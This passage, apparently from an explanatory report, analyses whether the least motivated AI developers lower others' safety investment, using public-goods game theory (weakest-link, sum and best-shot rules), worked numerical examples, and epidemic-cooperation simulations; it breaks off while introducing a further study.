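# Weakest-Link Effects in AI Safety Investment: Do the Least Motivated Developers Lower Everyone's Effort?

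## Safety effort as a shared good

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a small number of other companies train the most advanced AI models, and each decides how much to put into making its models safe. Safety work takes money, staff and computing power. It can also delay a release, and a company that holds a model back for more tests earns nothing from it in the meantime and may lose its lead. In this report, a developer is any company that faces this decision, and its safety effort is everything it accepts, including delay, to reduce the risk from its models.

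Some developers have stronger reasons than others to make that effort. One may have cautious corporate customers who would leave after an accident, while another has few customers to lose and is far behind its competitors. If several developers each choose their own level of safety effort, and one or two have little reason to choose a high one, does everyone's effort fall?

Economists have long studied a general version of this problem as the problem of public goods. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute to it. Street lighting is a textbook example because it cannot be limited to the households that paid for it. Each household therefore has a reason to let its neighbours pay, and the street may stay dark even though all of them would rather share the cost. In some models of public goods, but not others, the participants who gain least from the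 good lower everyone's contributions. The difference often comes from assumptions that are easy to miss.

### The public goods game

The standard model is the public goods game. Each of N players decides how much to pay into a common pool. A factor r multiplies the pool, and the players split the result equally, whether or not they paid in. Each player ends up with

payoff = (r / N) × total contributions − own contribution

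In the vocabulary of the field, players who contribute cooperate and players who withhold defect.

Take four developers, so N = 4, and let r = 2. Each can put $100 million into safety work that benefits all four, or put in nothing. If all four contribute, the pool of $400 million becomes $800 million of benefit. Each developer receives $200 million, and after subtracting its own $100 million it is $100 million better off. If nobody contributes, everyone gets zero. Now let one developer withhold while the other three pay. The pool is $300 million, the benefit $600 million, and each share $150 million. The three contributors clear $50 million apiece, and the one that paid nothing keeps the full $150 million. Here is the choice as any one of the four faces it, in millions of dollars:

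| Number of other developers that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 |

In every row, a developer ends up with $50 million more by withholding, because it gets back only r/N of each dollar it contributes, which is 50 cents here. The group gets back r dollars, which is two here. So when r is between 1 and N, each developer gains by withholding, even though all of them gain if all contribute. Outside that range the conflict disappears. If r is below 1, the safety work costs more than it is worth to the four together, and if r is above 4, a developer would recover its money even if it paid alone.

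*Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of choices from which no player would benefit by changing only its own. In the example, if all four developers contribute, any of them can raise its payoff from $100 million to $150 million by withholding, so universal contribution is not an equilibrium. If only some contribute, each contributor would also gain $50 million by withholding. If all four withhold, a developer that switched alone would go from zero to a loss of $50 million, so none would switch. Universal withholding is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though all four developers prefer universal contribution.

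Because the gap is a constant $50 million, an unmotivated developer that withholds makes the others poorer but doesn't change their best choice. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, a 2024 paper, describes the same property in terms of pairs. In an unstructured population, one round of the linear game is equivalent to each member playing a separate two-player game with every other member, so what one pair does doesn't affect any other pair.

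The same model can cover unequal developers if each has its own return instead of the common 50 cents on the dollar. A developer's motivation is then its return relative to the cost of contributing. A developer that gets back $1.20 for each dollar will contribute regardless of what the others do, and one that gets back 30 cents will never contribute. The unmotivated developer's choice leaves the total lower, but it does not reduce the motivated developer's contribution. A model needs a further assumption to produce that effect.

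### What developers share and what each keeps

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), published by both the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest treatment of whether safety effort is a public good. It applies the two usual tests. A good is non-rivalrous if one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A stable climate and a low risk of global war both pass these tests.

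Blomquist and colleagues find that some parts of AI safety are public goods and others are not. Computing power, research funding and skilled staff are ordinary private goods, since an engineer who is testing one company's model cannot test another's at the same time. A company can keep the knowledge its engineers produce, such as a new technique for inspecting models, secret for a while, but the authors expect it to influence practice across the field eventually, partly because AI researchers tend to publish early and openly. Everyone is safer when this work leads to fewer dangerous systems. The authors therefore conclude that companies may supply too little safety, because they pay the costs themselves and cannot capture all of the benefits.

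Shared research is the clearest example of safety effort as a shared good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public trust to hold training data, calls the safety of AI systems a public good and applies the idea to data that makes models safer. If one developer collects such data and others can use it, the others have a reason to wait rather than collect their own. The proposal adds that careful developers lose ground to careless ones only if customers do not reward safety enough, and it leaves open how large that reward is.

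Accidents are the second thing that developers share. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms racing to build human-level AI. In their model, a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it. A firm cannot protect itself even by leaving the race, and they use this to explain why firms might keep racing when the expected value of success has turned negative. Anthropic described a milder form of this shared risk in its S-1, the disclosure a US company files before first selling shares to the public. The October 2026 filing listed "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" among the risks to its business, even one that its own models did not cause, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include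 possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Risk sections tend to be exhaustive, so the entry doesn't show how much Anthropic expects to lose, but the company did tell investors that it is exposed to its competitors' mistakes.

Public trust is a third candidate, with some experimental evidence to support it. *The AI Double Standard*, a 2024 paper, describes an experiment with 720 participants in which a chatbot or a human assistant behaved immorally. Participants thought worse of both the offender and its whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. If customers and voters extend that attitude to companies, a careless developer's scandal also hurts careful developers. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured moral judgments about assistants, and a lower opinion of chatbots in general need not reduce any particular company's sales.

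However, a developer keeps some of the benefits of its safety work. Safer products can increase sales, prevent lawsuits and fines, and protect its reputation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how strong these incentives are. In the model, one developer trains a language model and rents it to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies suffer the reputational damage or penalties from these accidents, while the developer suffers no direct harm. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the developer can negotiate a higher access fee. But it captures only part of that extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry.

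By contrast, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from the rest. Competition can therefore raise safety where accidents are frequent and the firm responsible pays for them. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors of this sort and excludes catastrophic risks, where the private motives look weakest.

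Liability shows why, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns plus what its insurers will cover, so damage beyond that point does not increase what it expects to pay. Anthropic acknowledges the limit on insurance in its S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can also avoid paying for smaller harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In its example, someone uses a system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the harm falls on the victim, who is often not a customer.

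The effect of reputation is harder to judge. The previous edition of that review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that competition can push companies to skimp on safety, but that the damage a risky release could do to a company's reputation might be the stronger influence over the long run. It also noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market. A reputation for caution carries risks too. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026).

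In the game, private benefits are an extra return that goes only to the developer that makes the effort. In the example with four developers, each dollar a developer spends on safety returns 50 cents to it through the pool. If the same dollar also brings 30 cents in sales and avoided fines, the developer recovers 80 cents and still withholds. If the private benefit is 60 cents, it recovers $1.10 and contributes, even if it cares only about its own return. A public good can therefore be well supplied if enough of the effort pays for itself. Developers probably differ most in these private benefits, since a catastrophe would hurt them all but only some of them have customers who pay for caution.

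The mix also varies between kinds of safety work. Blomquist and colleagues separate work that stands apart from a model's abilities, such as incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms, from work that tends to improve those abilities, such as making a model more reliable. Their concern is that sharing the second kind spreads powerful technology. But a more reliable model is also a better product, so developers will probably do that work unprompted and neglect the first kind. A single figure for "safety spending" would hide this difference.

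The authors also have doubts about their own framing. Calling safety a global public good may blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. It may also discourage private research if companies come to expect that they must give the results away.

### Three meanings of degraded cooperation

The claim that unmotivated developers "degrade cooperation" can mean that the average effort falls, that the lowest effort falls, or that other developers cut back in response. These are different events, and one can happen without the others. Suppose that developers A, B, C and D each start with 10 units of safety effort, and that D then loses interest:

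| What happens | A | B | C | D | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D cuts, the others hold steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| D cuts, the others cut in response | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| D cuts, the others make up for it | 14 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| All four trim a little | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the others hold steady, the average and the minimum both fall, even though nobody has responded to D. If they make up for D's cut, the average ends higher than it began, but the minimum is still 2. A modest cut by all four could be better or worse than a deep cut by D alone, depending on what produces safety. It is worse if total effort matters, because it leaves 28 units rather than 32. It is better under a weakest-link rule, where the group gets only the smallest effort any member makes, because that minimum is 7 rather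 than 2.

Authors do not always distinguish these meanings. For example, in *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading*, Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour (2026) call their finding a "weakest link" problem, although they track the share of people who cooperate during an epidemic, which is an average.

A response is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a claim about causes. If four developers all cut their safety budgets in the same year, they may be copying one another, or investors may have pressed all four at once. Players in the linear game have no reason to react to one another, but developers in a race do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that when a company takes resources from safety to move faster, it lowers its rivals' expected place in the race, and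 they can win the place back by cutting safety themselves.

Developers have said things that fit this picture. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to an Anthropic provision that allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. These examples suggest that at least one developer's choices depend on those of others, but neither shows a developer cutting its effort because a rival did. Anthropic might never use the provision, and declining to slow down unilaterally leaves effort where it was. Such a dependence can also raise effort. In the model of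 Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer course gives its competitors a reason to slow down as well.

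## Three ways that separate efforts combine

In the linear public goods game, the benefit depends on total contributions, so a dollar from one player does as much good as a dollar from any other. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that efforts can combine in other ways, and illustrated one of them with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each islander can build a dyke against the rising sea, but once the water tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. An islander who builds a three-metre dyke has only one metre of protection if a neighbour's dyke is one metre high.

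Under the weakest-link rule, the level of the public good, X, equals the smallest effort that anyone makes. Under the sum rule, X is the total of all efforts, and under the best-shot rule, it is the largest single effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) illustrates all three with city walls. Attackers may cross an uneven wall at its lowest point, the strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders, or a city may have several walls of which only the highest matters. Varian applies these rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. These people differ in how much they gain from a working system and how burdensome they find the effort, and Varian shows which of them end up doing the work.

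### Four unequal developers

Suppose that developers A, B, C and D each choose a level of safety effort, which costs them one per unit, and that each receives

payoff = v × ln(1 + X) − own effort

Here X is the level of safety that all four developers share, and v is a developer's motivation. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of safety worth less than the one before. Let v be 9 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 2 for D. Varian uses the probability that a system works instead of the logarithm, and also lets costs differ. But a developer's choice depends only on the ratio of its benefit to its cost, so v alone is enough here.

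If a developer's own effort alone set the level of safety, another unit of effort would bring it a benefit of v / (1 + X) at a cost of 1. The developer would add effort until the two were equal, at X = v − 1. Economists call this its stand-alone level, which is 8 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D.

Under the weakest-link rule, if each developer starts at its stand-alone level, D's effort of 1 sets X for everyone. A gets a benefit of 9 × ln 2, or about 6.2, from that safety, but subtracting its effort of 8 leaves a net loss of about 1.8. If A cuts its effort to 1, X does not change and A has a net benefit of about 5.2. B and C also gain by cutting back, because effort above the minimum does not raise X, so all three match D.

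Once all four are at 1, no developer gains by changing its effort alone. One that raised its effort would work harder for the same X, and one that cut its effort would lower X and be no better off. The same reasoning holds at any common level below 1, including zero, so the Nash equilibria are all the common levels from 0 to 1. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves the general result that every common level up to the lowest stand-alone level is an equilibrium, and that there are no others. D's low motivation therefore changes how much effort the other developers want to make, which it could not do in the linear game.

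Under the sum rule, by contrast, A ends up supplying all the effort. A wants a total of 8, and everyone else wants less. When A supplies 8, another unit is worth only 7/9 to B, which is less than it costs, and still less to C and D, so they supply nothing. The outcome is the same if B starts by supplying 6. A raises the total to 8, B cuts back because that is more than it wants, and A makes up the difference until it supplies all 8. A ends with a payoff of 11.8 and B with 15.4, although B cares less about safety. Varian finds more generally that the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level and the rest free ride. Free riding is complete here because every unit of effort is assumed to cost the same. In the standard model that Cornes and Hartley start from, players pay out of limited incomes, and several of them may contribute.

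Under the best-shot rule, one developer again supplies all the effort, but it need not be A. Varian names the player with the highest ratio as the only possible supplier, whereas Cornes and Hartley show that there can be several candidates. If C supplies 5, A gets a benefit of 16.1 without supplying anything. A's net benefit would be only 11.8 if it supplied 8 itself, so it leaves the effort to C. B can be the sole supplier for the same reason. D cannot, because its single unit would give A a benefit of only 6.2, and A would rather supply 8 itself. There are therefore three equilibria, with X at 8, 6 or 5.

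### The same group with equal motivation

If all four developers instead have v = 6, the average of the original values, every stand-alone level is 5. Economists call a change from this equal group to the original unequal one a mean-preserving spread, because it makes the values more different without changing their average.

| Rule | X with v = 9, 7, 6, 2 | X with v = 6, 6, 6, 6 | Efficient X |
|---|---|---|---|
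| Weakest-link | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 23 |
| Best-shot | 8, 6 or 5 | 5 | 23 |

The efficient level of X maximizes the sum of the four developers' payoffs. Under the weakest-link rule, raising X by one takes one unit of effort from each developer, which subtracts 4 from that sum. The four values of v add up to 24 in both groups, so the combined marginal benefit, 24 / (1 + X), equals 4 when X is 5. Under the other two rules, one unit of effort from one developer is enough to raise X by one, so the efficient level is higher.

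Equality therefore helps the group under the weakest-link rule, raising the ceiling from 1 to 5 and the combined payoff at the ceiling from 12.6 to 23.0. Under the sum rule it hurts the group, lowering total effort from 8 to 5 and the combined payoff from 44.7 to 38.0. Both the equal and unequal groups fall far short of the sum rule's efficient total effort of 23.

The weakest-link ceiling depends on the least motivated developer, while the sum-rule total depends on the most motivated one. If only D's motivation rises, from 2 to 6, the ceiling rises from 1 to 5 and the total stays at 8. If only A's motivation falls, from 9 to 6, the ceiling stays at 1 and the total falls from 8 to 6, because B now supplies all of it.

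Varian also concludes that new members tend to make a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group, drawn at random, is more likely to contain both someone very willing and someone very unwilling.

Among equals, however, the weakest-link rule works best of the three, because a developer that cuts its effort also cuts its own protection and so cannot free ride. Varian shows that with identical players, the best equilibrium is efficient for any number of players. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, likewise expected free riding to be least under this rule and greatest under best-shot. In the unequal group, the efficient level is also 5, but D's payoff there would be −1.4, so it would refuse unless the others compensated it.

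### Why the outcome can fall below the ceiling

Under the weakest-link rule, D's motivation sets the highest level the four developers can reach, but it does not determine the level they end up at. Zero is still an equilibrium even when all four have v = 6 and would prefer 5, because a developer that expects the others to do nothing does best by doing nothing too.

A developer in the equal group that makes an effort of 5 gains 5.75 if the other three do the same, and loses 5 if any of them stays at zero. If those are the only possibilities, the developer needs to be at least 47 percent sure that all three will make the same effort. That requires about 77 percent confidence in each one, assuming that they decide independently. In a group of two, 47 percent confidence in the single partner is enough, but in a group of ten a developer would need about 92 percent confidence in each of the nine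 others, so large groups can fail through distrust alone.

Hirshleifer thought that players would settle on the highest equilibrium, since every one of them prefers it. He kept that view in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original article. Varian supports the choice with a version in which players move in turn and see what earlier players did. The first player knows that the next will match its effort up to the next player's own stand-alone level, so it has no reason to start below the ceiling, and the highest equilibrium becomes the only one. This works because the second player can see the effort the first has already made. If the first could secretly withdraw that effort later, the second would have to guess again.

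Cornes and Hartley are more doubtful, partly because people in laboratory experiments have not reliably chosen the best equilibrium. There are also theoretical grounds for doubt. In *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Carlsson and Ganslandt (1997) add a small random error to each player's effort in a weakest-link game with identical players. As the errors shrink towards zero, only one of the original equilibria survives, the one that maximises the game's potential. The potential is a single formula that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its effort.

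For the four equal developers, the potential is the benefit counted once, 6 × ln(1 + X), minus the total effort of all four. If they all choose the same level x, it equals 6 × ln(1 + x) − 4x, which peaks at x = 0.5, a tenth of the ceiling. The ceiling is 5 for any number of developers, but the peak is at 2 with two developers and at zero with six or more. Intuitively, extra effort is likely to be wasted when any developer may fall short, and having more developers makes it more likely that one will.

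So a low common effort does not prove that any member of the group is unmotivated. If D becomes more motivated, the highest effort the group could sustain can rise, but actual effort may not improve if everyone still expects very little effort from the others.

### Rules between the extremes

Few real goods depend only on the smallest effort. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses milder "weaker-link" cases, in which the smallest effort affects the result most but higher efforts still add something. One of its examples is protection against computer viruses. A network gains most when its least protected user improves, but a careful user also makes some difference.

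Hirshleifer's correction describes a simple way to write such a rule, which is to rank the efforts from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add the results. Weights of 1 for everyone produce the sum rule, while a weight of 1 for the smallest effort and 0 for the rest produces the weakest-link rule. Suppose the smallest effort counts in full and the other three count half. In the unequal group, A then makes an effort of 7, the others do nothing, and X is 3.5. D no longer caps the result, but A needs two units of effort to get one unit of safety. The equal group can end up anywhere from 2 to 5, so inequality might help or hurt, depending on which of those equilibria the equal group would have reached.

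Diminishing returns can also lead players to free ride, even when a good depends most on the smallest effort. In Arce and Sandler's illustrative two-player game, each player can give zero, one or two units, and each unit reduces the giver's payoff by 2. When both give two units, each ends up with 4. But in the version where benefits level off quickly, a player that drops to one unit ends up with 4.5. Equal contributions are then no longer an equilibrium at any level. Instead, one player gives one unit and the other gives nothing.

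Cornes and Hartley study a family of smooth rules that runs from the sum rule towards the weakest-link rule. They find a single equilibrium, rather than a range, for rules short of the weakest-link end. As the rule gets closer to that end, the equilibrium for identical players approaches a level that is usually below the ceiling and falls as the group grows. For the four equal developers, their condition gives 0.5 again. When all four efforts are equal and the rule is almost weakest-link, one extra unit from a single developer raises X by only about a quarter of a unit, because the other three efforts still limit it. Each developer then acts as if its v were 1.5 rather than 6 and stops at 0.5.

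The agreement with Carlsson and Ganslandt matters because the two papers change the game in different ways. One makes the players' choices less precise, and the other makes the rule that combines them less sharp. Together, the results make it hard to treat the highest equilibrium as the default forecast, though neither proves that real groups will stop at a tenth of what they could reach.

### When players do not know one another's costs

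So far, all four developers have known how motivated the others are. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) assume that each player knows its own cost of effort but only how likely each possible cost is for the others. Extra effort benefits a player only if every other player gives at least as much. Each player therefore discounts the benefit by the probability of that happening and, unless its cost is the highest possible, gives less than its stand-alone level. Everyone giving zero is still an equilibrium, so Barbieri and Malueg focus on the best equilibrium.

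In one of their examples, two players have costs between 0 and 1 per unit of effort. A player with a cost of 0.25 would choose an effort of 0.75 if it alone set the level. When both players' costs come from a distribution with an average of one third, their formula puts that player's effort at 0.5. If the partner's cost is instead equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, for an average of one half, the player's effort falls to 0.29, although its own cost has not changed. The partner also puts in less effort than before, even when its own cost turns out to be low, so the mere possibility of an unwilling partner can reduce effort.

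Inequality and effort are related less simply here than in the four-developer example. The published version, *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019), confirms that everyone benefits when one player's costs are likely to be lower, but it also shows that making the players more alike can lower their payoffs. This is because a wider spread of costs can include more very low costs as well as more high ones. A player with low costs is then more likely to have a partner who will match its contribution, so it gives more.

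Communication can help if it is precise. Barbieri and Malueg's draft adds a stage in which players announce their costs before choosing an effort, and nothing stops them from lying. If they can state exact figures, honesty is an equilibrium, and everyone then puts in the effort that the player with the highest cost prefers. A player's announcement affects the result only when its cost is the highest, and telling the truth then gets it the level it wants. But if players can say only whether their costs are likely to be low or high, neither can believe the other, because each wants its partner to expect low costs and therefore put in more effort.

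### Does the dyke example work?

Brooks accepts the mathematics but argues that Anarchia illustrates it poorly, because islanders can build dykes around their own land, not only along the shore. If two people split a square island down the middle, each has a shoreline equal to two sides of the square, and a wall along their boundary adds the length of one more side. An islander who wants more protection than their neighbour wants can therefore get it for one and a half times the cost per metre of height. The careless neighbour no longer determines how safe the careful one is, and can even save money by relying on the inner wall.

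In the four-developer example, if A could protect itself in this way at a cost of 1.5 per unit, D's cap would no longer limit it. A would choose a level of 5 and end with a payoff of 8.6, compared with 5.2 at the weakest-link ceiling. At the same price, B and C would also do better by protecting themselves than by staying at the common level of 1. The weakest-link result thus depends on nobody being able to buy separate protection at a reasonable price, an assumption unrelated to motivation.

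Brooks finds the same gap in other standard examples. A wartime convoy supposedly moved at the speed of its slowest ship, but convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort because it was fast enough to go alone. An enemy can break through one part of a military front without the whole front collapsing. These cases show that people misapply the rule, but it would still fit protection against a harm that reaches everyone and that no private wall can keep out.

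Private protection also changes what the islanders gain by cooperating. If two people each wall in their own land, and the second uses the first one's inner wall, they need wall equal in length to five sides of the square, compared with four if they build together. In Hirshleifer's version they must trust each other to avoid a flood, but in Brooks's version each can stay dry alone, so they would cooperate mainly to save on building costs.

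## Unequal motivation and unequal influence

On Anarchia, a careless islander limits everyone's protection because the sea comes in over the lowest dyke. Noori and colleagues also blame "weakest links" for poor cooperation, but in their epidemic model no single person's effort sets the level of protection for everyone. Cooperation in the model rises when people differ in how many others they meet and falls when they differ in how much they lose from an infection.

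### A public goods game in an epidemic

The model represents people as nodes in a network, with links between those who meet. Each person is either susceptible or infected, and either cooperates or defects. Cooperators take a burdensome precaution, such as keeping their distance from others, which adds to a common pool and makes infection less likely.

Each person forms a group with their neighbours, so someone with four neighbours plays in five groups: their own and one around each neighbour. Each group of G members plays the public goods game with a multiplier r and a contribution of c_G. An infected person also loses c_I in every group. If N_c of the other members cooperate, one group gives these payoffs:

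| State | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible cooperator | r × c_G × (N_c + 1) / G − c_G | −0.1 |
| Susceptible defector | r × c_G × N_c / G | 0.6 |
| Infected cooperator | r × c_G × (N_c + 1) / G − c_G − c_I | −5.1 |
| Infected defector | r × c_G × N_c / G − c_I | −4.4 |

In the example, a person belongs to a group of five in which two others cooperate, with r = 1.5, a contribution cost of 1 and an infection cost of 5. By cooperating, the person contributes 1 and gets back 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. The precaution is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the share of time the person spends infected by more than 14 percentage points, since 0.14 × 5 = 0.7.

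Precautions are very effective in this model. An infected person passes the disease to a susceptible person with a probability of 0.5 if both defect, 0.005 if only one cooperates, and 0.00005 if both cooperate. Infected people eventually recover and can catch the disease again.

The simulation picks one person at a time. In 99 cases out of 100, only that person's health can change. In the remaining case, the person compares their payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's choice. The higher the neighbour's payoff, the more likely the person is to copy. Behaviour therefore changes much more slowly than the disease spreads.

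At r = 1.5, the public goods game alone would produce no cooperation, so any cooperation is a response to the epidemic. Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour (2024), in *Co-evolution of Cooperation and Epidemic Spreading*, had already studied populations in which everyone was alike, and asked which benefit of the precaution people were responding to. Cooperation spread when the precaution protected the person taking it, but when it was better at protecting others, cooperation fell slightly in a well-mixed population and more on a lattice, where infections also rose. Precautions that protect others make the neighbourhood healthier, so each person has less reason to take any.

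People in this model contribute mainly to protect themselves. They resemble a developer that invests in safety because safer products sell better, and whose competitors benefit as a side effect.

### Well-connected people raise cooperation

To study unequal contacts, Noori and colleagues compared three networks with an average of four neighbours per person. The first was a square lattice of 1,024 people, each with exactly four neighbours. The second was a random network of 1,000 people, in which links are random and the number of neighbours varies moderately. The third was a scale-free network of 1,000 people, in which most have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. The infection cost was 10 for everyone. The researchers ran each case 100 times for a million steps and averaged the results over the last thousand steps.

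Cooperation was higher on the two irregular networks than on the lattice, and the disease died out there at lower values of r. On the lattice, cooperation was often too weak to eliminate the disease without a high r. Once the disease was gone, cooperation collapsed because precautions no longer protected anyone, and it returned only when r was high enough to support it without an epidemic. A low share of cooperators can therefore be a sign of success in this model, so it has to be read together with the number of infections.

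It is odd that hubs should help, because they normally make epidemics worse. According to a standard formula that Noori and colleagues use, a disease can spread if

(α₀ / μ) × (⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩) > 1

Here α₀ is the probability of infection, μ is the probability of recovery, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbours, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. If all of 100 people have four neighbours, the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is 4. If 95 of them have three neighbours and five have 23, the average is still four, but the ratio rises to 8.75. With the recovery probability of 0.3 from the earlier version of the model, the disease can spread at an infection probability of about 0.03 instead of 0.075.

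But the hubs' exposure also gives them a strong reason to take precautions. If a tenth of the population is infected, someone with three neighbours has 0.3 infected neighbours on average, while someone with 40 has four. When hubs protect themselves, they also stop passing the disease on, which removes the network's main routes of transmission. Noori and colleagues therefore call hubs "leverage points" and describe their advantage as an asymmetry of influence.

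However, hubs are also the people most likely to fall ill, so they have more motivation, in the relevant sense, as well as more influence. (An infected hub incurs the infection cost in more groups, but it also incurs the contribution cost in more groups, so the ratio of the two costs stays the same.) Comparing networks therefore cannot show whether influence would help without the extra motivation.

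Another of their simulations comes closer to separating motivation from influence. It connects the same people through two networks, one that spreads the disease and one on which they play the game and copy each other. In the main version, the disease network is scale-free and the game network is random, so the people most exposed to the disease are no longer the ones whose choices others see most. Cooperation was lower and infection higher than when both processes used the same network, whether random or scale-free. Swapping the two networks gave a similar result. Influence therefore seems to help most when the influential people also have the most at stake.

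Noori and colleagues also ran the model on two networks of real contacts, one among 134 students at a French high school and one among 410 visitors to an exhibition in Dublin. The epidemic again produced cooperation that the game alone did not, although the choices were still simulated.

### Unequal costs lower it

To study motivation, Noori and colleagues returned to the random network of 1,000 people and changed only the cost of infection. The cost was 5 for everyone in one set of runs, while in the other each person's cost was drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. This is a mean-preserving spread, because the average stays at 5. They again ran each case 100 times, for 100,000 steps each time.

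With unequal costs, fewer people cooperated and more were infected. The population needed a higher r to eliminate the disease, and cooperation appeared only at a higher probability of infection. The lattice and the scale-free network gave similar results. Noori and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation to unequal motivation. People who lose little from an infection have little reason to take precautions, so they keep defecting and keep the disease circulating. That raises everyone's risk and makes cooperation less rewarding, until the population is "dragged down by its least motivated members".

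This explanation has two parts, that people with low costs stop cooperating and that others then cooperate less because of them. The curves for this comparison show the share of cooperators in the whole population, not separately for people with low and high costs, so they do not show how much each part contributes.

Unequal motivation can lower average cooperation even if nobody reacts to anyone else. Suppose a precaution cuts the time a person spends infected by 30 percentage points, and people take it when its benefit exceeds its burden of 0.7. If the harm from infection is 5 for everyone, the benefit is 1.5 and everyone takes the precaution. If the harm instead ranges evenly from 0 to 10, the 23 percent of people for whom it is below 2.33 don't take the precaution, and cooperation drops from 100 to 77 percent. People with above-average harm are more motivated than before, but they don't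 offset the drop because they were already cooperating.

The claim about others is less certain, because free riders who spread the disease also give everyone else more reason to take precautions. In Noori and colleagues' own simulations, a more infectious disease led to more cooperation. Cautious people should therefore partly compensate for careless ones, whereas under the weakest-link rule A, B and C cut their effort to match D's.

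The same calculation shows that unequal infection costs could also raise cooperation. If the precaution cuts time infected by only 10 percentage points, it is worth 0.5 to someone with an infection cost of 5, so nobody in the equal population takes it. In the unequal population, the 30 percent whose cost is above 7 do. Noori and colleagues found that cooperation appears at a higher probability of infection when costs are unequal, whereas by this reasoning it should appear at a lower one, because the people with most to lose would start first. A likely reason for the difference is that people in their model copy whoever earns more instead of weighing their own costs, so the result may not hold under another update rule.

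### A drag on the group, not a veto

Noori and colleagues take the term "weakest link" from Hirshleifer, but no part of their model follows the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets everyone's benefit. In a group of four cooperators and one defector, with r = 1.5 and no infections, the pool of 4 becomes 6 and everyone receives 1.2, which leaves each cooperator with a net gain of 0.2. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone would receive nothing and each cooperator would lose 1.

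The disease passes between individuals, so it doesn't follow a minimum rule either. A cooperator's precautions lower the probability of catching it from an infected defector from 0.5 to 0.005. Like the inner wall that Brooks adds to Anarchia, they protect the careful from a careless neighbour. But living among defectors is still risky, because a cooperator has about a 39 percent chance of catching the disease at least once in 100 such contacts.

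The disease can disappear even if some people defect. If defectors are scattered at random over the random network, and we ignore the small risk that cooperators still run, the formula for the spread of the disease implies that it dies out once defectors make up less than about 12 percent of the population. Imitation tends to produce clusters of defectors, which would make the disease harder to eliminate, but a single defector in a population of cooperators still cannot keep an epidemic going.

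Poorly motivated members therefore lower the group's result roughly in proportion to their numbers, whereas under a true weakest-link rule one such member is enough to lower it to their level. The difference is large for a group as small as the leading AI developers. A group of four motivated developers and one unmotivated one could still be fairly safe if safety works like this epidemic, but not if it works like Anarchia.

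### Unequal risk without copying

Unequal motivation also does harm in a model with a different kind of game and no imitation. Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, simulated 200 agents that learn by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that have brought good results. In random groups of six, each agent contributes either a tenth of its wealth or nothing. If at least three contribute, the group avoids a disaster. Otherwise each agent risks losing 70 percent of what it has left, and the probability of that loss is higher for one half of the population than for the other.

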